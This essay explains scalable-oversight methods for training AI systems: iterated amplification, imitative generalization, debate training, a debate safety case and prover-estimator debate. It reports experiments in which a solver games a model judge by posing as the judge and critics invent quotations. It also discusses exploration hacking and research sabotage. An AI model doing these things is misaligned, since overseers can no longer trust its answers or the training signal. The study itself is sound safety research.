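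A model can also improve in a loop without any outside labels, if it labels its data by a better method than the one it is being trained to use. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained classifiers like those developers use to detect harmful requests or dangerous actions by AI systems. They had a Qwen model reason at length about each case before labeling it, then trained the model to give the same verdicts immediately, as a single token. This training also improved the verdicts it gave after reasoning, so it could relabel the data more accurately. After five rounds, its performance was approaching that of a model trained on the correct labels.

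Five rounds are too few to rule out a later collapse like the one in self-training on mathematics problems. The gain from each round presumably also depends on how much better the model judges with reasoning than without it. If it came to judge equally well without reasoning, another round of labeling would add little.

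## What iterated amplification relies on

Martin and Roger's classifiers improved because the model judged better after reasoning than without it, so the judgments it made after reasoning could be used to train it to judge without reasoning. Iterated amplification similarly relies on a person who can consult several copies of the learner answering better than one copy would alone. The learner trains on the person's answers until it answers as well as the person did. The person can then consult copies of the improved learner, and should again answer better than one copy would alone.

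### What each part of the loop trains

In their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues run four processes at once. A person answers a sample of questions with help from one model, the learner, and software records every subquestion, reply and answer. A second model, the imitator, trains on these records to predict what the person would ask and conclude. The imitator takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the learner's help. The learner trains on these questions paired with their final answers.

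One task uses a *permutation*, a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position. Suppose the question is where item 5 ends up after 13 applications. The person asks the learner where item 5 is after 6 applications, then where an item starting at that position ends up after 6 more, and looks up the last application directly. If the final position is 40, the learner trains on "item 5, 13 applications: 40".

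So the learner trains on questions and answers. The subquestions affect it indirectly, by making the answers more accurate. Christiano and colleagues expect a sophisticated learner to take over choosing the subquestions. It would then train on these intermediate steps too, which can have the benefits described earlier.

The learner must also be able to answer the subquestions. If its training questions never involved 6 applications, its replies about item 5 would be useless and the label for 13 applications would usually be wrong. Christiano and colleagues require the training questions to include every subquestion that comes up, as well as the questions the developer cares about. This was easy to arrange in their experiments, but for realistic tasks they leave it to the system's designer.

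Mistakes can build up from one level to the next. The person can answer questions about 2 or 3 applications without help. For 4 to 7 applications, the person uses the learner's answers to those easier questions, and three more levels extend the range to 63. Suppose the learner gets 99% of the easiest questions right, copies its labels perfectly at every later level, and its mistakes are independent. Each answer needs two correct replies from the level below, so the accuracy of the labels falls to 98%, 96%, 92% and 85% over the four later levels.

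### Five algorithmic tasks

Besides permutations, the learner had to evaluate variables defined in terms of one another, add up the values of a function over all inputs matching a pattern, find the shortest path between two points in a network, and find the label attached to a group of connected points. The person was replaced by a hand-written program that could split each kind of question and look up single facts, such as whether two points were neighbors.

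The learner solved all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with a model trained on correct answers. The main benefit was that the outside expert had to supply far less. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification needed fewer because splitting a question is simpler than answering it.

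The experiments show that the loop can work without anyone supplying answers to the hard questions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split up realistic questions. The experiments compare the two training methods only by accuracy on new problems of the same kinds, so they give no evidence about behavior off-distribution. They also do not test the screening-off argument, because the two models trained on different data. The learner's replies were random early in training, so many of the amplified labels must have been wrong.

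These results are now eight years old. In more recent loops, such as those of Martin and Roger and of Shafayat and colleagues, a model still learns from an improved version of itself, but without a person. These loops can't show how well a person could coordinate the copies. But the collapse of self-training by majority vote shows that such a loop needs something to keep its labels tied to the right answers, which is the person's role in amplification.

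### Better answers to more questions

Advocates of amplification rely first on correct labels for questions that an unaided person would get wrong. They also rely on wider input coverage, since a person with helpers can answer questions they would otherwise have to skip. Both change the learner's training data, and neither requires the learner to reproduce the person's reasoning.

Christiano and colleagues think it is important that the learner is free to find its own method rather than copy the person's. They note that splitting a problem into parts can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

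Christiano and colleagues come closer to relying on inheritance when they discuss values. They hope the learner will pick up a person's value judgments while it learns to make good decisions. In their example, the person compares two designs for a public transit system by asking copies of the learner about cost, reliability and who would benefit, then deciding how much each consideration matters.

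The learner can pick up the person's judgments from the answers. If the person repeatedly prefers an expensive design that serves poor districts to a cheap one that does not, the labels reflect that preference. But the rules "serve poor districts" and "build more stations" might both fit those labels. Which rule the learner applies to an unusual city depends on its prior, unless someone also labels designs for such cities.

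### Continued labeling when single mistakes are affordable

Third, advocates rely on continued labeling. If the model starts receiving unusual designs, the developer can have the person and helpers label some of them, and retrain the model. As with DAgger, the labels then cover the situations the model actually encounters.

This leaves a period in which the model handles the new inputs before it has trained on them. Christiano sets that problem aside with an assumption he calls *low stakes*. It requires that no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average performance over a long time is important. It also requires that the developer can collect data and retrain before much harm is done. In particular, AI systems must not be able to seize control or corrupt the training process before then.

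He states the goal as a bound. Let *T* be the number of decisions, ρ the most that one decision can cost, and *k* the number of decisions before new data affect the model. Compared with a well-aligned model, the total loss should be at most of the order of

ρ*k*√*T*

Suppose a bad contract review costs at most €100 and the developer retrains after every review. Leaving out constant factors, the bound for 10,000 reviews is €10,000, or €1 per review. If new data take 50 reviews to have an effect, the bound rises to €50 per review, and it takes 25 million reviews to bring it back down to €1. If a single review could cost the firm €10 million, the bound would be too high to be reassuring.

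The standard proof of such bounds applies when the loss is *convex*, which roughly means bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training can get stuck. Neural networks do not have convex losses, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them and says the experiments he knows of are consistent with this.

He uses the low-stakes assumption to isolate the problem of getting good labels, and does not claim that the real world is low-stakes. That problem remains serious even when every decision is small. He warns that if people cannot understand what the AI systems are doing, the situation can deteriorate in a thousand small steps. Retraining on each step wouldn't help if the labelers approved of it, so continued oversight still depends on correct labels.

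### Finding background knowledge for the labeler

People may be unable to label new inputs, even with time to think, if doing so requires lessons from a dataset too large to read. A network trained on that dataset could absorb the lessons, but its answers on new inputs would depend on its own prior. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) suggests extracting the lessons in a form that a person can use, an approach later called imitative generalization.

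Call the old dataset *D* and the new, unlabeled inputs *D*\*. The developer searches for background knowledge *Z*, such as a few pages of rules and estimates, that maximises

log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *Z*)

Here Prior(*Z*) is how plausible a person finds *Z*, and P(*y* | *x*, *Z*) is the probability the person gives to label *y* for input *x*, assuming *Z* is true. The sum runs over all the examples in *D*. The person considers one example at a time and never has to read the whole dataset, because a model learns to predict these judgments and makes most of them.

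The person then uses the best *Z* to label a random sample of *D*\*, and a model trained on that sample predicts the labels for the rest.

In the earlier dataset, every long contract had a bad clause and no short one did. One candidate for *Z* reads "a contract is faulty if a clause contradicts the client's instructions" and another reads "a contract is faulty if it has more than 20 pages". Both predict the labels equally well, so the sums are equal. If the person finds the first candidate 1,000 times as plausible as the second, it scores higher by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The person will then label short contracts with bad clauses "faulty", and the final model will train on examples that separate the two rules.

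But the data can outweigh the person's sense of what is plausible. Suppose the old labelers overlooked some bad clauses in short contracts, so that the rule about clauses gives the recorded labels an average probability of 95% and the rule about pages gives them 97% (using geometric means). The rule about pages then gains about 0.021 per contract and overtakes the other after roughly 330 contracts. So the method can break ties between rules sensibly, but a systematic error in *D* can still end up in *Z*.

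The final model never reads *Z* and learns from it only through the labels on *D*\*, so the screening-off argument still applies.

### Helpers that are trained models

A few pages of *Z* would rarely hold everything a large network can learn from *D*. Christiano therefore imagines *Z* as something like a library, too large for anyone to read in full. A model would produce passages on request, and amplification or debate would help the person work out what *Z* implies about each input.

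In the comments under *Learning the prior*, jon crescent objected that the helpers are also trained models. If they learned to help on *D* and then help with *D*\*, the method still relies on how a network behaves off-distribution, which it was supposed to avoid.

Christiano replied that the developer should train the helpers on both *D* and *D*\*, or use separate helpers for each, and never train helpers only on *D* and then run them on *D*\*. The commenter accepted this. The answer seems right to me only in the sense that the proposal can be made consistent.

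Iterated amplification shifts the difficulty to producing labels for the helpers. Someone has to build up these labels on *D*\* itself, starting with questions that a person can answer alone.

Christiano was more worried about *Z*. He wrote in the same discussion that *Z* might have to be about as large as an ordinary network, and look a lot like its weights, to compete with it. He also wrote that finding a version people can reason with might just be the original problem in another form. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later review, also makes strong criticisms, though it aims to balance scepticism and optimism.

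### What random checks can guarantee

Christiano argues for the last step on the grounds that the model's training sample and the inputs it handles afterwards both come from *D*\*. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, thought this misdescribed the benefit. Many functions fit the training labels, so good answers still depend on the learner's prior, even on inputs of the same kind. A model might also tell training from later use by some detail, such as the date.

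Hubinger's main reason for favoring this approach is that the developer can check the model's answers. The person with access to *Z* can label any input in *D*\*, so the developer can pick answers at random while the model is in use and compare them with the person's. If 300 random checks find no mistake, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Hubinger argued that plain amplification offers no comparable standard for questions beyond the training set. The ideal answer would take an impossibly large tree of people and subquestions, and the practical substitute relies on the model being tested.

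Rohin Shah replied that this was ordinary validation, which only needs the checked and unchecked answers to come from the same source. Hubinger largely agreed, but he also wanted to allow checks in which the model justifies its answer and the person judges the justification. These checks could take much less work, but they are weaker because they assume that an answer is right if the person finds the justification convincing.

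Neither kind of check gives much information about very rare failures. In a comment on *Learning the prior*, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that a model trained on *N* answers and then used for 10*N* more could give a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10*N*) each time. It would have about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that his method bounds only average quality and that rare failures need a separate remedy. But he argued that without good labels on *D*\*, a developer could not recognise a bad answer, and so could not begin any such remedy.

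### Yudkowsky's objections to amplification

Yudkowsky doubts that the labels would be good enough. In a written exchange with Christiano, he imagines a large group of people who each work for one day, pass messages to one another and never see the whole problem. They start out knowing only arithmetic and have to invent an advanced method for training neural networks. Yudkowsky thinks they could succeed only by carrying out steps they do not understand, like clerks executing a computer program by hand. Their good intentions would then not affect the result, because none of them could tell what it was for.

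The group's final answer, which serves as the label, might be wrong or harmful even if every message within the group was well meant. The learner would still train on it.

Christiano agrees that a system made of well-intentioned parts can be harmful. He argues that the harm comes from particular kinds of optimization, such as searching for whatever wins approval. He wants to start with weak agents that don't do those kinds of optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing any, and repeat. Whether this is possible depends on how far people can break difficult thinking into harmless pieces. Both men consider this unsettled, and Christiano proposed testing it with experiments on simple tasks where their predictions differ.

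Yudkowsky's second objection concerns what a labeler can check. A developer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out radio signals. If the labeler looks only at the solved cube, a program that also sends signals gets the same label as one that doesn't, so training does not favor the harmless one. Yudkowsky says an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem because it would have that person's properties and no others. But an imitation that is only good enough to fool people could differ from the person in any way that people cannot detect.

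Christiano concedes that exact imitation is implausible and says he doesn't rely on it. He wants an overseer that is smarter than the model and can see some of its internal reasoning, so that the program with the hidden signal gets a worse label. He also wants methods to search for inputs on which the model would behave badly, or to establish from its internals that it wouldn't. The overseer improves the labels, and the search adds inputs to label. Inspecting the internals goes beyond labeling. He regards both this inspection and building the overseer as hard, unsolved problems.

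The two also disagree about how much accuracy is enough. Yudkowsky imagines a group that exchanges a quadrillion messages, in which a billion well-chosen false ones would corrupt the result. That is one message in a million, so someone checking messages at random would need about 3 million checks for a 95% chance of finding a false one. Christiano again proposes searching for failures deliberately instead of relying on random samples. He also wants a design in which a less capable imitation makes more mistakes without becoming dangerous, so that the labels do not have to be perfect. A person can often catch independent mistakes by asking several copies the same question, but copies of one model may well share a mistake and all give the same wrong reply.

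## What debate training passes to the debaters

In a debate, a copy of a model can win by exposing a mistake on the other side, whereas amplification doesn't reward any copy for finding a mistake that they all share.

A developer who has run debates about 2,000 contracts can get two kinds of trained model from them. One is a new model trained on only the contracts and the winning answers. Its training data doesn't include what the debaters said, so the screening-off argument applies to it just as it does to a model trained on a single lawyer's labels. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that developers mostly use self-play in roughly this way, to generate training data for weaker models.

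Debate also trains the debaters themselves. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody has to run debates after training, because a debater can give only its opening answer. But that answer comes from weights that were also trained for arguing and rebutting, so debate may teach the model more than training on a list of correct answers would.

### The debater's update

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, one debate changes a debater's weights by

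η (*r* − *b*) Σ ∇ log π(*y*ₜ | *c*ₜ)

The sum runs over the debater's own turns. *y*ₜ is what the debater wrote on turn *t*, *c*ₜ is the question and everything both sides had written before that turn, ∇ log π is the gradient of the log-probability, and η is the step size. The reward *r* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The *baseline* *b* is a typical reward, such as the debater's recent average. Subtracting it makes the debater's words more likely after a win and less likely after a loss.

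Suppose a debater has a 30% chance of quoting two contradictory clauses and otherwise complains vaguely about the drafting. When it quotes them, the gradient on its score for quoting is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. With a baseline of 0.5 and a learning rate of η, a win raises that score by 0.35η and a loss lowers it by the same amount.

The judge affects this calculation only through *r* and through *b*, an average of earlier rewards. If we replaced the judge with a table that gives the same verdict on every transcript, and kept the same starting weights and seed, every update and every later debate would stay the same, as with the lookup table of contract labels. The judge's unspoken reasoning therefore affects the debaters only if it changes a verdict.

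*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which the judge, a language model, at first wrote about 3,000 words on each solution. The model being trained received only a number, the share of the judge's votes in its favor.

A table of one run's verdicts is no use for a run with a different seed, because the debates will be different. Irving and colleagues propose a more practical substitute, a reward model that decides most debates in the human judge's place. They would compare its verdicts with the human's on the same debates. However, high agreement on early debates isn't enough, because the debaters will learn to write whatever wins with the reward model, including arguments that it overrates.

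### What reaches the debaters besides the verdict

A win-or-lose verdict carries at most one bit of information, and an average of 0.47 bits if one side wins 90% of the time. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes, which allows nine different rewards and so at most 3.2 bits. By comparison, identifying which two of a contract's 100 clauses contradict each other takes about 12 bits.

But the debaters also receive the opponent's arguments, which are part of *c*ₜ. If the opponent quotes clause 40, the debater practices answering that quotation. In self-play the same weights usually write both sides, so when an argument wins for the opponent, the model becomes more likely to use it the next time it plays that role. Self-play can also produce situations that a file of contracts and answers would not contain, such as defending a correct answer against an invented quotation.

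The critic can also change how often an answer is rewarded, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose the critic makes only vague complaints, and the answer "sound" wins 80% of debates about a certain kind of contract. With a baseline of 0.5, the average value of *r* − *b* is 0.3, so training makes that answer more likely. If the critic then learns to find the contradictory clauses, the same answer may win only 30% of the time. The average falls to −0.2, and training makes the answer less likely.

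A developer can also write the judge's reasons into the transcript, for instance as comments between rounds. The comments then become inputs to later turns, so a substitute judge would have to reproduce them as well as the verdicts. Like the other intermediate steps, the comments change the training data.

### Debaters that search and debaters that learn

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits in 2018. They trained a judge to recognize a digit from six randomly chosen nonzero pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters then saw the whole image. One claimed the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel until the judge had six. The honest debater won 88.9% of the debates. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time when the pixels were random, and the honest debater won 85.2% of the debates.

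The liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance. When the liar instead won whenever the judge guessed wrong, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

These debaters chose each pixel by searching through 10,000 continuations, without any learning. The experiment therefore supports the claim that debate can produce better labels, but it can't show how training on debates affects a debater.

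In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The debaters answered questions about short stories that they could read, while the judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted from the stories. One debater defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one, and each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its answer. For comparison, the researchers also trained *consultants*, which argued for an assigned answer without an opponent.

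With this training, the debaters' estimated win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The consultants became more persuasive, convincing the judge about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

With training, the debaters almost doubled the amount of text they quoted, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Arnesen and colleagues also tried a different judge, GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Win rates under this judge and the original one had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the debaters had mostly learned what persuades judges in general, while the consultants had learned more about the quirks of one judge.

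Rebuttals seem to have mattered little. The judge was right 77% of the time after reading debates and 75% of the time after reading side-by-side speeches by two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. One-round debates, in which nobody can reply, gave the same accuracy as two-round debates. The debaters also trained on both sides of every question and were rewarded for defending wrong answers as well as right ones, so the training gave them no general push towards honesty.

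### A critic for mathematics answers

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the model chooses its own answer. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both a solver, which writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and a critic, which argues against it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes on whether the final answer is right. If the solver's reward is *r*, the critic's is 1 − *r*. The control run has no critic. The researchers used the true answers only to measure results, except in one further run, where they trained the model on them directly.

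Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert passages in which it posed as the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such passages by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed close to the peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

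Some of this stability may come from slower training, because the run with the critic used a quarter of the learning rate and half of each batch went to training the critic. A second experiment is more informative on this point. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critic helped further.

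The critic shows that little of a developer's intention reaches a debater except through the reward. Even a critic prompted to confirm correct solutions earned 1 − *r*, so by late in training it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic prompted to attack. The solver likewise learned to ignore a prompt to give wrong answers, and solved the problems correctly.

Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge mistook for quality. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think current debate training will produce critics that exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. They report that this happened in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, where the solver became more accurate while the critic won with spurious objections.

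The gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones was much smaller when the rewards came from the model judge, with or without a critic, than when they came from true answers. Kenton and colleagues do not know why. The smaller gap isn't necessarily good news, because a trick that persuades the judge works on any problem, while memorizing a true answer doesn't help on a new one. The result is consistent with the screening-off argument, because the judge and the answer key gave different rewards.

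### Skills and honesty outside debates

The solver writes its solution before the critic replies, so its higher accuracy means it got better at answering without a debate, at least on similar problems. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) also reports that models improved both in debates and alone after training on their first answers and on the answers they gave after reading a debate. But that training rewarded the first answers directly, using answers that a program could check, so the models might have improved at answering alone even without any debates.

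There is less evidence about honesty. Kenton and colleagues measured whether answers were correct and left deception and scheming to later work. Their run with a weakened judge gives some reason to doubt that debate training makes a model honest. The critic routinely made up quotations from the solver's text, while the solver, which used the same weights, became better at mathematics. A model can evidently learn to be accurate in one role and dishonest in another if training rewards both.

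### What the debate safety case relies on

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The system works in an offline data center that the company regularly resets, and its tasks exclude questions of value.

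The argument has four steps. First, training has brought the debaters close to an *equilibrium*, in which neither could win more by changing its strategy. Second, in any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time. Third, continued training keeps that fraction small during use. Fourth, the setting is low-stakes, so a few wrong answers cannot cause a disaster.

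Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so they need correct answers to win but don't need the debaters to acquire the judge's care. Random mistakes by the judge should average out over training, but systematic ones would reward wrong answers, and they expect ruling these out to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They do not consider the argument strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in other safety-critical industries, where a safety case guides the handling of hazards throughout a system's life.

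### Obfuscated arguments

The second step, that honesty wins in equilibrium, depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. One problem for this claim is the *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) credits the problem to 2020 work by Beth Barnes, in which such arguments arose naturally in experiments.

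In their example, a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two secret 300-digit primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but no known method could find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater must choose one to challenge, and has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the false one. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten again. After three rounds, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the range the honest debater has chosen contains the factor.

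The judge sees a series of unrefuted claims and may well declare the dishonest debater the winner. The update then makes the debater more likely to argue that way again. Training on more debates won't fix this, because almost all of them will end the same way.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply with a protocol in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the *prover*, divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. It earns the size of the estimator's error if it has the direction right and loses that amount otherwise. The debate continues on the chosen subclaim, and a human checks the last one.

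For the ten ranges, the estimator can give each subclaim a probability of 90%. If the prover bets that one of these is too low, it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average it gains nothing. The same is true if it bets that the probability is too high. The prover would also earn a small reward if its main claim agreed with the estimator's estimate, but the estimator has run the quick test, which shows that the number isn't prime. The prover therefore no longer gains by hiding the flaw from both sides.

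The drawback is that some honest arguments lose too. An honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the prover concludes that most studies find that it works. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this conclusion, so the chance that it is wrong is at most four times each study's chance of error. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, the chance of a wrong conclusion can be 100 times each step's chance of error.

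This factor also affects how fast the debaters can learn. If it is *F* and the debate has *d* levels, training needs on the order of *F*^*d* debates before it gets a useful signal. With three levels, that is 64 debates for a factor of 4 and a million for a factor of 100. The computation the estimator may need also grows quickly with the number of subclaims at each step. The bound on this computation includes a multiplier that is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

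The main theorem of an earlier version contained an error, so the researchers changed the definition of stability and published a corrected proof in July 2026. The new theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, but the proof constructs it using the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that debate is meant to settle. It is still unknown whether gradient descent can find such an estimator from verdicts alone.

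### Exploration and continued training

Even if honesty wins in equilibrium, training may not reach that equilibrium, because a judge cannot reward an argument that a debater never tries. Buhl and colleagues are particularly concerned about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them.

They therefore require evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. For example, a developer could have a trusted model try many arguments and check whether any earn more reward than the debaters' own arguments. But they do not know how to get a robust guarantee, and they call this a major gap in the safety case.

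The plan for continued training is to debate every answer or action during use and to retrain the model regularly. The low-stakes bound on the total loss from *T* decisions then gains a second term and becomes

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε*T*

where ε is the error rate that remains after debate training. With the earlier figures (ρ = €100 and retraining after every review), an ε of 1% makes both terms €10,000 for 10,000 reviews. For a million reviews, the first term falls from €1 to €0.10 per review, but the second stays at €1. Retraining cannot reduce it, because the mistakes that remain are ones that debate rewards or fails to notice.

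Buhl and colleagues hope for something beyond rewards. They think that if a theorem guaranteed a low error rate, developers should in practice take seriously the possibility that the system shares their intentions, or at least isn't badly misaligned. But a model whose goal is the truth and a model whose only goal is winning would write the same things in every debate that honest arguments win. The verdicts would be identical, and the learner's prior would influence which of the two models training produces.
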